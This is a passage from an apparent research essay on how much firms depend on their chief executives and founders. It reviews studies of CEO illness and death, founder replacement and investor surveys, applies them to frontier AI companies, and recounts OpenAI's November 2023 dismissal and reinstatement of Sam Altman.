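Illness is a different test because the company keeps its chief executive but temporarily loses most of their work. In *Do CEOs Matter?*, Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020) matched hospital records to company accounts for 12,753 Danish firms between 1996 and 2012. They compared years when a chief executive was hospitalised with other years at the same firm under the same person, so the results can't be explained by weak firms having less healthy leaders.

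A chief executive's ten-day hospital stay reduced operating profitability by half a percentage point, or 5.8% of its average level. Investment and asset growth also slowed, and financial distress became more likely. The effect seems large for ten days because people are away from work for much longer than they are in hospital. Employees who spent four to six days in hospital missed an average of 39 days of work that year, compared with seven for those with no stay.

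Bennedsen and colleagues also tested the reverse explanation, that the state of the business affected the illness, and their results held each time. A chief executive might hurry back to a thriving company, which would link short hospital stays to good profits. They therefore predicted the length of each stay from how often Danish patients with the same condition had long stays. Poor results might also make a chief executive ill, so they repeated the test using only conditions that doctors don't link to stress. Finally, they looked at the deadliest diseases, for which nobody would delay treatment until work was quiet.

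The losses were larger at growing companies, at family-controlled ones, in industries with highly educated staff, and under younger chief executives. When a senior manager other than the chief executive went into hospital, the effect was about half as large.

A chief executive's temporary absence can't show how well a company would do under a permanent successor. Its effects may understate the loss, because the chief executive can postpone large decisions until returning, or overstate it, because a deputy filling in for a few weeks has less authority than a new chief executive would.

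Long illnesses that end in death are even harder to interpret. Jenter and colleagues found 80 cases in which they could date the first public news of the illness. Shares hardly moved on that news but rose an average of 2.05% around the announcement of the chief executive's departure. Investors appear to have been relieved, which suggests that some sick executives stay in office longer than shareholders would like.

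### Founders who died

Listed companies have usually survived their riskiest years, so researchers can't use their share prices to measure how much a young company depends on its founder. Private start-ups have no daily share price, so researchers have to use accounts and tax records, which show what happened to the business but not what investors thought of it.

In *Do Entrepreneurs Matter?* (2015), Becker and Hvide studied 16,127 Norwegian companies founded between 1999 and 2007. Each had at least one employee in its first year and a founder who owned more than half the shares, and 205 of those founders died before the end of 2010. Becker and Hvide paired each company whose founder died with a similar one, started in the same year, whose founder lived, and compared how the two changed. If sales fell from 100 to 70 after a death while sales at the matched company grew from 100 to 110, they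 would estimate the death's effect at −40, because the company would probably have grown too had the founder lived.

The deaths reduced companies' survival by about 25% and doubled the probability of bankruptcy. The companies showed no sign of catching up after four or five years, although Becker and Hvide had expected a dip followed by a recovery. Sales fell much more than employment, so sales per employee also fell.

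Becker and Hvide tested whether the harm came from losing the founder in particular or from any sudden change of leader at a young company. They compared the deaths of founders who were running their companies with the deaths of hired chief executives, and the founders' deaths did much more harm. Incompetent heirs don't seem to explain the result, because companies that relatives owned together were harmed less. Becker and Hvide think this supports Hart and Moore's explanation of why young companies struggle to raise money.

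Most of these companies had only a handful of staff. In the 2015 version, Becker and Hvide found clear harm at companies with five to eight employees but none among the largest fifth, perhaps because those companies differed so much from one another. According to Monash University's *Can a company survive the sudden death of an entrepreneur?*, they later enlarged the sample to 73,000 companies and counted anyone who had owned at least 10% at the start as a founder. That gave them nearly 1,500 deaths. In the published version, *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance* (2022), a founder's death reduced sales by about 60% on average. Small start-ups mostly suffered by closing, while those that were larger by this sample's standards survived but grew less.

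Using American census records, Kim and Kim (2026) found in *The Evolving Impact of Founders on Startup Employee Retention* that significantly more employees left start-ups after a founder died prematurely. The effect was stronger in older and larger start-ups, and among employees who had worked with the founder for longer. Kim and Kim think this is because skills, relationships and culture adapt to the founder over the years.

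The loss of an early employee, like the loss of a founder, can have lasting effects on a start-up. Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues (2023), in *Early Joiners and Startup Performance*, studied the deaths of people who had joined American start-ups as employees in the first year. Employment and revenue remained lower for at least ten years, whereas the death of someone who had joined later caused only a small, temporary decline. If a founder leaves with several early colleagues, the company may therefore suffer a second lasting loss, and outsiders could easily attribute the combined loss to the founder alone.

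### Founders whom investors replaced

*Founder Replacement and Startup Performance* (Ewens and Marx, 2018) covers 11,929 American start-ups that were founded between 1995 and 2008 and raised venture capital, which is money from funds that buy stakes in young companies and often take seats on their boards. About 15% of these start-ups replaced at least one founder. Almost 40% of the founders who lost their position appear to have stayed at the company in another role.

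Companies that replaced a founder were less likely to go public or be sold, but this may be because investors replace founders when a company is already in trouble. To find out whether replacement itself does harm, Ewens and Marx needed a factor that made replacement more or less likely but didn't depend on how the company was doing.

Ewens and Marx used changes in the law on non-compete agreements, which stop employees from moving to a competitor. Courts or legislatures in 14 states made these agreements easier or harder to enforce. Start-ups replaced founders more often where weaker enforcement let experienced executives change jobs more easily, and less often where enforcement became stricter. They then looked at whether the extra replacements that came with a larger supply of candidates led to better results.

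With this method the result reversed, and replacing the founder made a listing or an attractive sale more likely. The increase was larger when the founder had held one of the top jobs. It was also larger when the founder left the company altogether, which is surprising if founders matter mainly for knowledge the company needs, but a former chief executive who stays on may get in the successor's way.

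The method assumes that non-compete law affects a start-up's success only by making founders easier or harder to replace. This is doubtful, because weaker enforcement also makes it easier for start-ups to hire engineers from competitors and for competitors to hire theirs. If start-ups gained more people than they lost, Ewens and Marx would wrongly attribute some of the benefit to the new executives.

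Chen (2021), in *New Firm Performance and the Replacement of Founder-CEOs*, found more mixed results among 4,172 Danish start-ups. Companies that replaced the founder were much more likely to fail, but those that survived grew considerably faster. Chen suggests that founders' abilities don't always match the quality of their businesses, so replacement is most likely at the worst and the best companies. Weak founders would then be replaced by more capable managers and strong founders by less capable ones, which makes the average effect of replacement a poor guide to either case.

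### Why death harms and replacement can help

Becker and Hvide's results and Ewens and Marx's can both be right, because a founder may die whether or not the company can spare them, whereas investors replace a founder when they expect to gain from it. Ewens and Marx's method also gives most weight to companies that made the change because a suitable successor had become available, so it provides little evidence about companies whose investors would have kept the founder whether or not a successor was available.

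In a hypothetical group of 100 start-ups, 20 would be worth $5 million more if an available outsider replaced the founder, and 80 would be worth $5 million less. If investors replace only those 20 founders, the average change is a gain of $5 million. If accidents remove founders at random and the same outsiders take over, the average change is a loss of $3 million. The difference comes entirely from which founders are replaced.

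The companies also differ. A Norwegian founder with most of the shares and four employees may be the only person who knows the customers. A company with venture capital has usually hired other managers, and its investors can recruit through their network. In Rajan's terms, it has already made the founder more replaceable. The studies also measure success differently. Ewens and Marx counted listings and attractive acquisitions, which few start-ups achieve, while Becker and Hvide tracked sales and survival. Replacing founders could increase both great successes and failures, as Chen's results suggest.

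The effect of a leadership change also depends on who initiates it. *Young Firm Manager Turnover and Performance* (Wang, 2019) studied senior managers in young British companies who had better opportunities elsewhere because of a government policy to support businesses in certain areas. Departures prompted by these opportunities harmed the companies the managers left. Those companies had not chosen the timing, often had no successor ready, and lost someone other employers wanted. This is closer to a founder leaving for a rival than to a planned replacement by investors.

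### Applying the results to AI companies

In Jenter and colleagues' sample, the largest third of companies lost nothing on average when their chief executive died, which suggests that a frontier AI company would lose little, judging by size alone. But half the companies in their wider sample of 449 deaths had assets of less than $92 million, so the results for large companies may not extend to one worth a trillion dollars. Size also protects a company partly because one person's decisions affect less of the work. This is less true when a chief executive makes a few enormous decisions, such as how many hundreds of billions of dollars to commit to computing power.

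Most other characteristics point towards a larger loss. Altman and Amodei are in their early forties, well below the age at which shareholders tend to welcome a change, and Anthropic has only just listed. Both companies are growing quickly and depend on highly educated staff, two conditions under which chief executives' hospital stays did more harm to Danish companies. The figures for young founders and newly listed companies can't be added together, because many companies are in both groups, but an abnormal return of around −5% would be in line with them. At Anthropic's listing valuation of nearly $1.5 trillion, that would be a loss of about $75 billion. This would understate the full loss, because the departure discount would already have lowered the share price.

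The start-up studies are harder to apply. OpenAI and Anthropic are young, but they have large staffs, products and revenue that wouldn't disappear quickly, so a 60% fall in sales at a Norwegian start-up doesn't show what would happen to them. A new AI laboratory with a few dozen researchers and no product is more like the start-ups studied, except that its investors may have put in billions of dollars. Kim and Kim's finding about staff probably applies best, and it gives some reason to doubt that employees become less attached to a founder merely because the company grows.

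None of these studies followed a company that lost its leader during a funding round. Price falls of the size they report would do little to prevent a round from closing. A company worth $1 trillion that needs $50 billion must sell a 4.8% stake. If its value first fell by 13%, as in the worst tenth of sudden deaths, it would have to sell 5.4%. The greater danger to a company that relies on outside capital is that investors wait to see who takes over, and a study of share prices can't measure that delay. The share price of a listed backer, such as Microsoft's in November 2023, is a poor guide because it also reflects the rest of the backer's business.

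Death is also probably less damaging than a contested dismissal, after which the chief executive can take staff and relationships to a competitor. Quigley and colleagues cite a 1999 study in which Hayes and Schaefer found that shares reacted worse when a chief executive left for another company than when one died suddenly. Hayes and Schaefer had expected this because executives hired away by other companies are likely to be better than average.

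A board that dismisses a popular founder can take only limited reassurance from Ewens and Marx's results. In venture-backed companies, investors usually support the change and help find the successor. A board that acts against its investors' wishes can't count on that support or help, and it may not have a successor who is willing to stay. Because investors and employees know the board can reverse a dismissal, investors also have a reason to withhold money, and employees to threaten to resign, until it does. After a death, they can only decide whether to support the successor.

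## How much investors weigh the founders: experiments and surveys

Another way to judge a founder's importance is to look at how investors choose companies. If they pay more for a start-up because of who runs it, they presumably expect to lose something if that person leaves. But founders with good records also tend to have good ideas, so a high price for a well-known founder's company could reflect the founder or the idea.

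### An experiment on a start-up platform

In *Attracting Early-Stage Investors* (2017), Bernstein, Korteweg and Laws separated the two by giving different investors different information about the same company. They used AngelList, a website that matches start-ups with investors. Laws was its chief operating officer, and AngelList ran the test partly to improve its emails.

AngelList regularly emailed investors about promising start-ups. Each email described the business and how much money it was raising. AngelList included each of three other details only if it was impressive enough: the founders' background, the company's sales or user growth, and its existing backers. The founders' background qualified, for example, if they had studied at Stanford or worked at Google.

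In the experiment, AngelList randomly left out some of the qualifying items. One investor might read about the founders and the sales, another only about the founders, and a third only about the sales. Investors would take a missing item as a sign that there was nothing special to report. Everything else about the start-up stayed the same, so any difference in interest between the groups had to come from the missing item.

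According to the 2014 draft of *Attracting Early Stage Investors*, AngelList sent 16,981 emails about 21 start-ups to 4,494 investors over eight weeks in 2013. The typical start-up had two founders and three employees and wanted to raise about $1.3 million. Of the investors who opened an email, 82% had backed start-ups before and 60% had founded one.

Investors clicked through to the start-up's full profile from 16.5% of the emails they opened. Including the founders' background raised the click rate by 2.2 percentage points, or 13%. Sales information raised it by 1.6 points and the names of existing backers by 1.0, but both effects could be due to chance. The estimate for sales isn't far below the one for founders, so the experiment doesn't rule out that sales matter too.

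Bernstein and colleagues also separately analyzed the emails AngelList would have sent anyway, which included every qualifying item. In these emails, the founders' background seemed to add 4.6 points, more than twice the true effect, because companies with impressive founders were attractive in other ways too. Simply comparing the prices of start-ups with and without famous founders risks overstating the founders' effect in the same way.

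The 18% of investors who had never backed a start-up responded to all three items, while experienced investors responded only to the founders' background. Experienced investors may have learned that founders are the best guide to success. Bernstein and colleagues also suggest that beginners may be less sure of their ability to judge people, so they look for other reassurance.

Investors might care about founders because able founders will run the company better, or because a founder with many other options has chosen this idea, which suggests that the idea is good. The difference matters if the founder later leaves, because the company loses the founder's ability but the idea is as good as before. If founders mattered only as a sign of a good idea, investors who specialised in the start-up's field should have cared less about the founders, because they could judge the idea themselves. They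 responded to information about the founders just as strongly as other investors did, which Bernstein and colleagues treat as suggestive evidence that investors value founders' ability.

Investors asked for an introduction after about 15% of clicks, and AngelList recorded an investment after about 3%, though the true figure may be nearer 6% because many deals go unreported. For every 10,000 opened emails, there were 1,650 clicks, 250 introductions and 49 recorded investments. Including the founders' background in those emails would bring 220 more clicks and, at the same rate, six or seven more recorded investments. But the rate might not stay the same, because everyone who clicked could read about the founders in the full profile before deciding whether to invest. Bernstein told Zimmerman (2015), in *Shai Bernstein*, that the experiment studied the first stage of filtering, when an investor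 might narrow 1,000 business plans to 50 meetings.

The experiment also compared impressive founders with apparently ordinary ones, all still at their companies, so it did not test how investors react to a departure. Investors can ignore an email without losing anything, but shareholders have already paid for their shares when a founder leaves.

Job seekers seem to care more than investors do about who else has backed a company. In *Do Startups Benefit from Their Investors' Reputation?*, Bernstein, Mehta and colleagues ran a similar experiment on AngelList's job site and found that the same start-up attracted significantly more interest when job seekers learned that a top-tier investor had funded it. If well-known backers pulled out after a founder left, the company might therefore struggle to hire as well as to raise money.

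### What venture capitalists say

Gompers, Gornall and colleagues surveyed 885 venture capitalists at 681 firms for *How do venture capitalists make decisions?* (2020). According to NBER's *How Do Venture Capitalists Make Decisions?* (2016), the survey ran from November 2015 to March 2016, and most respondents had come through leading business schools or a training fellowship for venture capitalists.

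When choosing investments, 95% of firms considered the management team important and 47% ranked it first. Another 37% gave first place to the business model, product, market or industry. The answers varied a good deal by type of investor, as these figures from Gompers and colleagues' 2016 working paper show:

| Type of firm | Ranked the team first | Ranked a business factor first | Team the main reason for successes | Team the main reason for failures |
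|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 47% | 37% | 56% | 55% |
| Early-stage | 53% | 32% | 64% | 60% |
| Late-stage | 39% | 42% | 42% | 48% |
| Healthcare | 32% | 55% | 42% | 34% |

Early-stage investors may concentrate on the team partly because they have little else to judge. Almost a third of them did not forecast companies' finances, compared with 7% of late-stage investors. Late-stage investors put slightly more weight on the business than on the team, which suggests that a company depends less on its founders as it grows. But the late-stage investors in the survey mostly backed companies far smaller than OpenAI or Anthropic.

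Of the firms surveyed, 92% listed the team among the causes of their failed investments, more than listed any other factor, while only 9% listed their own contribution. Hindsight may partly explain this, since managers look worse once a company has failed, and it is more comfortable for investors to blame them than to admit choosing a bad market. Gompers and colleagues think the answers were honest because hardly any investors claimed the main credit for their successes either, but investors can be honest and still misjudge why a company failed.

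An investor can truthfully say in the survey that the team matters most and still dismiss the chief executive the following year. *How Do Venture Capitalists Make Decisions?* (Gornall, 2019) notes that investors often improve a company by replacing its founders, and cites an earlier finding that only about a third of venture-backed companies still have a founder as chief executive when they go public.

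Founders usually have to earn their shares by staying for several years, an arrangement called vesting. Gompers and colleagues scored investors' willingness to negotiate each contract term from −100, for no flexibility, to 100. On vesting, early-stage investors averaged −20 and late-stage investors −4, so early-stage investors apparently have more to lose if a founder leaves. This evidence is indirect, because the survey had no question about what investors would do if a founder left.

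### Companies that outlast their managers

Venture capitalists call the management team the jockey and the business the horse. *Should Investors Bet on the Jockey or the Horse?* (Kaplan, Sensoy and Strömberg, 2009) tested which lasts longer. The study followed 50 venture-backed companies from an early business plan to a stock market listing, typically about three years later, and where possible to an annual report three years after that. Most had no revenue at the start.

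Only one of the 50 companies changed its line of business. At listing, 72% had the same chief executive as in the business plan, and by the later report 44% did. These figures count the seven companies that had no chief executive at first as having changed. Excluding those companies, the shares are 84% and 48%. Turnover was higher among the next four executives, of whom 54% remained at listing and 26% at the later report.

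Kaplan and colleagues found a similar pattern among non-financial start-ups that went public in 2004. Only 7.5% had changed their line of business, but about half of the venture-backed ones no longer had a founder as chief executive.

Kaplan, Sensoy and Strömberg conclude that an investor choosing between a slightly better business and a slightly better team should prefer the business, because it is easier to replace a weak manager than to fix a weak idea. In their main sample, companies that already had patents or specialised physical assets at the start replaced more of their managers. This fits Rajan's argument that founders become easier to replace once their company owns something that others can run.

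Kaplan and colleagues studied only companies that went public, which could hide the effect of losing a founder. Suppose 100 start-ups all have a sound business, and 40 of them lose their founder. Of those 40, 10 go public, compared with 30 of the 60 that keep their founder. Someone who studied only the 40 companies that went public would find that a quarter had thrived without their founder, and might conclude that founders hardly matter, even though losing the founder halved a company's chance of going public. Kaplan and colleagues accept that failed companies might look different, but doubt that including them would change their conclusion.

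In newer research, Young Soo Jang and Steve Kaplan studied one American venture capital firm's internal records from 2015 to 2021. The firm was good at spotting which start-ups would raise at least $1 million, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Should the 'Jockey' Come Before the 'Horse'?* (2025). But the product and market predicted sustained growth better than the founding team did, which suggests that investors put too much weight on founders.

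One firm may not be typical. But even if investors do overrate founders, a departure can still hurt a company that needs money, because the next investors may make the same mistake and refuse to fund a business that would have done well under someone else.

### Paying for founders who may not stay

Investors can reasonably pay much more for a start-up because of its founder and still expect the company to outlast that founder. Suppose a start-up will be worth $1 billion if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. At the start, it has a 20% chance of success under its founder and 5% under the best available replacement. Once it has a working prototype, the chances are 50% and 30%. After it succeeds, a replacement could run it almost as well as the founder.

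| Stage | Value with the founder | Value with a replacement | Loss if the founder leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business plan | $200 million | $50 million | $150 million (75%) |
| Prototype | $500 million | $300 million | $200 million (40%) |
| Established business | $1,000 million | $900 million | $100 million (10%) |

The founder accounts for three-quarters of the price at the beginning and a tenth at the end. An early investor is paying mainly for the founder's work over the next few years, and the company keeps the results if the founder later leaves. So the investors Bernstein and colleagues studied could be right to look at the founders first, even though most of the companies Kaplan and colleagues followed eventually changed chief executive.

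The loss shrinks much faster as a percentage than in dollars, and in this example the dollar loss is largest at the prototype stage. A 10% loss at a company worth $1 trillion would be $100 billion. A frontier AI company may never fully reach the last row, because it must continue developing new models to keep its customers, and each model is partly a gamble.

### What investors pay for AI founders' records

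Some investors now put very large sums into AI companies that are still at the business-plan stage. David Silver left Google DeepMind and became a director of a new company, Ineffable Intelligence, in January 2026. By April, according to Fortune (2026), it had raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion in Europe's largest ever seed round (a start-up's first substantial funding). PYMNTS's *Former Google DeepMind Scientist Targets $4 Billion Valuation for New AI Lab* cites a February report in the Financial Times of an expected pre-money valuation of $4 billion, so the $5 billion is probably post-money.

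Less prominent researchers have also raised large sums. Behnam Neyshabur and Harsh Mehta left Anthropic in December 2025, and six months later their company, Mirendil, announced that it had raised $200 million at a $1 billion valuation without a product (The Next Web, 2026). Elorian, co-founded by the former DeepMind researcher Andrew Dai, raised $55 million at a $300 million valuation (Bloomberg, *Former DeepMind Researchers Bet on Visual AI With New Startup*, 2026). In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab, whose founders came largely from OpenAI, raised a larger first round than Ineffable's.

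These valuations may owe as much to the cost of computing power as to the founders' talent. If all three are post-money, Ineffable sold 22% of itself, Mirendil 20% and Elorian 18%. In Gompers and colleagues' survey, 63% of early-stage investors said they set a start-up's valuation from the amount they were investing and the stake they wanted, and their average target was 20%. A company that needs $1 billion for computing and sells the usual 20% will be valued at $5 billion almost automatically.

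The founders' records still matter, because few unknown researchers could raise $1 billion. But the records may determine how much money investors will entrust to a founder, with the valuation then following from the share of the company that investors customarily buy. These deals also made the news, while former employees of the same laboratories who tried and failed to raise money are much less visible. The average value of having worked at DeepMind or Anthropic is therefore probably lower than these rounds suggest.

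Investors in such a company also risk less at first than its valuation implies. Venture capitalists usually buy preferred shares, which entitle them to get their money back before the founders receive anything if the company is sold or shut down. If Ineffable's investors have that right, they could recover most of their $1.1 billion by shutting the company down if Silver left the day after the round closed. If the company had already spent $800 million on computing, they could recover at most $300 million in cash, plus whatever its technology sold for. Investors therefore depend more on the founder as the company spends, until it has built something a successor could run.

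A seed valuation also does not measure what the founders' former employer, Anthropic, lost. If Mirendil's $1 billion valuation is post-money, it includes $200 million of new cash, and the rest reflects investors' hopes for a new project that the founders control. Anthropic kept its models, customers and remaining researchers, and may have replaced the two founders for a small fraction of $1 billion.

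The rounds show that prominent AI researchers can find other backers within months. As Hart and Moore's model implies, this strengthens their bargaining position, so an AI company has to pay more to keep its key people, even if it could survive without them.

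## OpenAI in November 2023: the investors, the share sale and the staff

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday, 17 November 2023. By Sunday night Microsoft had offered him his own laboratory, and by Tuesday night he was chief executive of OpenAI again. Investors had agreed a price for OpenAI shares before the dismissal, so their behaviour over those five days provides evidence about the effect of removing him that later funding rounds can't. But Altman's prospects, the staff's intentions and the status of the board's decision all changed together, so it is hard to say what the investors were reacting to.

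### The pending share sale

The deal was a tender offer led by Thrive Capital, the venture capital firm run by Josh Kushner. Clark, in *Thrive Capital to Lead Purchase of OpenAI Employee Shares*, first put the valuation at $80 billion or more, and by November the usual figure was $86 billion. Mathews (2023), in *OpenAI’s venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table*, reports that investors had bought $300 million of existing shares in April 2023 at a valuation of $29 billion, about a third of the November figure.

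The Information, a technology news site, reported that Thrive's group planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock, and possibly more, from employees and other holders. $1 billion was a little over 1% of the company's value. Sound Ventures, the actor Ashton Kutcher's investment firm, had committed about $100 million. The stock consisted of rights to part of OpenAI's future profits, which holders could sell much as they would sell shares.

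If OpenAI's 700 or so employees had sold the whole $1 billion in equal parts, each would have received about $1.4 million. The real amounts must have varied widely, and some former employees were selling too. At April's price, someone expecting $3 million would have received about $1 million.

If the sale failed, OpenAI would have as much cash for computing as before, but the employees it most needed to keep might lose a large payout. The sale is therefore better evidence of what outsiders would pay for OpenAI without Altman than of whether OpenAI could have funded itself without him.

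### From Friday to Sunday

GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reconstructed the weekend from documents in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. The directors told Altman at noon in California that he was being removed, and published the news immediately. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. The night before, they had told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that she would be interim chief executive. Murati phoned Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, 10 to 15 minutes before the directors spoke to Altman. Thrive and other investors also had only minutes' notice, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Investors Try to Get Sam Altman Back as CEO*.

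Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and a co-founder, resigned within hours, and three senior researchers followed. That weekend, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote to colleagues that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign.

Thrive put its planned investment on hold within hours of the dismissal, according to a New Yorker investigation copied on Readwise. *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, a summary of the investigation, adds that Thrive signalled it would go ahead only if Altman returned. At that point, staff had not yet written their letter and Microsoft had not made an offer.

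On Saturday OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told employees that the decision to remove Altman had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's finances, safety or security. He attributed it to a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board. Still, The Wall Street Journal reported that some corporate customers were looking at other suppliers. Three former employees who had planned to sell shares told The Information that they now expected no sale, or a lower price.

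Microsoft and Thrive were meanwhile helping to organise a campaign to bring Altman back. Altman told investors he would want a new board, and was discussing a new company that would hire former OpenAI staff. Clark, Mascarenhas and Gardizy reported on Saturday, in *If Sam Altman Returns to OpenAI, Board Will Go*, that he was in talks about returning. By that night the share sale "appeared safe", according to an update to The Information's story. Reuters' *OpenAI's $86 billion share sale in jeopardy after Altman firing* dates the original story to the same day, so the outlook for the sale had reversed within hours. OpenAI's products and accounts had not changed since that morning, but Altman's return now looked likely.

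On Sunday the talks deadlocked over who would sit on the board and what its role would be (Chang, Ludlow and colleagues, *Race to reinstate Sam Altman as OpenAI CEO reaches impasse*, 2023). Microsoft wanted a settlement before the stock market opened on Monday, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman reportedly won’t return as OpenAI CEO despite investor push* (2023). The directors instead hired a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Just before midnight, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI laboratory at Microsoft.

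### From Monday to the revived sale

By Monday most of the staff were threatening to follow Altman, and the share sale looked lost again. Fortune (2023) described it as "effectively dead on arrival". OpenAI's venture investors also feared that their existing holdings might become worthless, according to Beltran (2023).

Altman spent Tuesday negotiating and exchanged texts with Nadella about who should join a new board. Late that night, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. The Information reported that the share sale was again expected to go ahead at the same $86 billion valuation, but it could not find out whether Sound Ventures would still take part.

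The planned sale still valued OpenAI at $86 billion at the end of November, according to a CNBC report carried by Newsio (2023), but its deadline had moved to 5 January. Founders Fund, an existing backer, would not be buying. CNBC's source gave no reason, and the firm may never have planned to buy. The New York Times reported in February 2024 that the sale was completed at a valuation of at least $80 billion. The final valuation may therefore have been slightly below $86 billion, but it was far above April's $29 billion.

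### Why the investors had so little power

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a commercial arm in 2019 to raise money from investors. The nonprofit's board controlled the commercial arm, and only a minority of the directors could have a financial stake. The directors had a duty to the nonprofit's mission but no duty to protect investors' returns, and OpenAI had warned investors in its operating agreement that the mission came before profit. Altman held no equity.

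This left the venture firms, which included Sequoia Capital, Khosla Ventures and Tiger Global, with few remedies. Most of them had invested through the April tender offer, which gave them a claim on profits but no control over the company. Some investors took legal advice about suing the board, Tong, Hu and Godoy reported on Monday in *OpenAI investors considering suing the board after CEO's abrupt firing*. They feared losing hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the Aaj News article of the same title (2023). But Mathews's sources could not yet say what a lawsuit would allege. A lawsuit would also have taken months, while the staff were threatening to leave within days.

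Microsoft had somewhat stronger rights. Its first investment, in 2019, gave it a say over "Major Decisions", which included mergers, dissolution and changes to OpenAI's structure. The other limited partners had contributed so much less that Microsoft effectively held a veto over these decisions. But it had no seat on the board, and the veto did not let it stop the directors from dismissing the chief executive.

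The investors' main leverage was money they had not yet paid. Thrive could refuse to complete its purchase of employees' shares without breaking off relations with OpenAI or going to court. A refusal would first hurt the employees, whose departure the board had most reason to fear. Thrive may not have intended this, since any cautious buyer might have paused, but the possibility of a refusal still gave hundreds of employees a financial reason to want what Thrive wanted.

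### Microsoft's offer

By 2023 Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and owned 49% of the commercial arm. It also supplied OpenAI's computing power as its exclusive cloud provider under the 2019 agreement. In May 2026, Nadella testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit in Oakland that Microsoft couldn't build separate supercomputers for itself and OpenAI. It had therefore diverted scarce capacity from its own AI teams and accepted "a massive dependency" on OpenAI, he said, according to GeekWire.

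OpenAI depended on Microsoft at least as much. In Hart and Moore's theory, a founder who quits has to leave the company's assets behind, which limits what the founder can demand. Altman would have left very little behind by moving to Microsoft, which already owned the computers on which OpenAI trained its models and held a licence to use and sell OpenAI's technology. Nadella testified that Microsoft would not have lost that technology if OpenAI had imploded. Microsoft had publicly promised to keep working with OpenAI, and it did not need to threaten to cut off the computing supply.

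By Saturday evening, Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and were ready to file them on Monday morning. Microsoft estimated that taking on the OpenAI team would cost roughly $25 billion, enough to match employees' pay and unvested shares. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) gives a higher figure from the trial, up to $29 billion.

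The $25 billion estimate works out to about $36 million for each of 700 employees, and 29% of OpenAI's $86 billion valuation. It mostly measures what OpenAI had promised its staff, at a share price that assumed OpenAI would succeed, so it may not show how much value OpenAI would have lost if they had left. The staff may have been worth much more than that to Microsoft, or less. Microsoft had a lot to protect, since a memo to its board in January 2023 had projected a return of $92 billion on its investment, according to Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*.

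Nadella told the court that he made the offer because employees were planning to leave in large numbers, and he did not want them to start their own company or join rivals such as Google. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he said, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. He had first worried that the dismissal might conceal fraud, a security failure or other serious misconduct, The American Bazaar reported, but the directors never gave him a clear explanation.

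Atkins reports that Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that Microsoft helped run the campaign for it. Both accounts can be true if Microsoft pressed for Altman's return without making it a condition of anything. Nadella had a reason to play down Microsoft's influence, since Musk was accusing Microsoft of helping OpenAI betray its charitable purpose. Nadella's remarks at the time suggest that he would have accepted either outcome. On 20 November he said that Altman would be working with Microsoft wherever he was, according to Fortune (2023).

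The venture firms were in a weaker position than Microsoft. If OpenAI's staff moved to Microsoft, Microsoft would have the people, the computers and a licence to the technology, while the other investors would own part of a company with few employees. Microsoft and Thrive both wanted Altman back, but Thrive had no good alternative.

### Microsoft's share price

Microsoft's shares fell 1.7% on Friday 17 November and rose 2.1% on Monday to a record $377.44, according to CNN (2023). Friday's closing price was $369.85, according to Databoks. Based on the 7.43 billion shares in Fortune's calculation, Microsoft's market value fell by about $47 billion on Friday and rose by about $56 billion on Monday. Both amounts are several times the $13 billion the company had invested in OpenAI. Over the two days, the shares rose about 0.3%.

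These are raw returns, not abnormal ones, and correcting for the market's movement could change the dollar figures a great deal. If Microsoft's shares normally moved in line with the market, each 1% rise in the market on Monday would explain about $27 billion of the gain. Other large technology companies also rose that day. Nvidia gained 2.3%, and with Nvidia as the benchmark, Microsoft's abnormal return would be slightly negative. Nvidia is a poor benchmark because it was about to publish its results and was itself exposed to news about AI, but the comparison still shows that the $56 billion can't be read as the value investors placed on Altman.

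Friday's fall is no easier to interpret, because most of the day's trading took place before the dismissal became public at about three in the afternoon in New York, an hour before the market closed. Nadella announced the new laboratory on Sunday night, so Monday's price already reflected Microsoft's plan to hire Altman. Investors therefore had only about an hour of regular trading in which they knew of the dismissal but not of that plan.

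### The staff letter

By Monday morning more than 500 of OpenAI's 700 employees had signed a letter to the board, according to Confino (2023), in *OpenAI's meltdown*. By evening nearly all of them had. They threatened to quit and join Altman at Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him, and they accused the board of lacking "the competence to oversee OpenAI". Murati, the board's choice as interim chief executive, signed first. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed too, although he was one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman.

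Employees had a strong financial reason to sign the letter. The share sale was weeks from completion, and events since Friday suggested that it depended on Altman's return. Moving to Microsoft would not have fully made up for losing the sale, because Microsoft's estimate, as GeekWire describes it, covered pay and unvested equity. Employees who were about to sell shares they had already earned would have left those shares behind in a collapsing company. Those with the most to gain from the sale therefore had reason to prefer Altman's return to OpenAI, which was the letter's first demand, over his move to Microsoft.

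Money can't explain everyone's actions, though. Nearly the whole staff signed the letter, presumably including recent recruits with few shares to sell. Brockman and the three researchers were the first to resign, on Friday evening, before Microsoft had offered anybody a job. Their resignations are better evidence of loyalty to Altman, or of anger at the board, than the signatures, which put jobs at risk only if the board refused.

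The letter's language suggests that employees signed partly out of anger. They had learned of the dismissal from a public announcement, and the directors never gave them a fuller reason. By Monday they had their third chief executive in four days. An employee who thought Altman easy to replace could still have concluded that these directors should not be running the company.

The signatures are weak evidence of what signatories thought of Altman. Sutskever signed even though he had written a report for the other directors accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". In May 2026, according to Piedmont Exedra, he told the court that he changed sides and backed Altman's return because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI, and called it "a Hail Mary".

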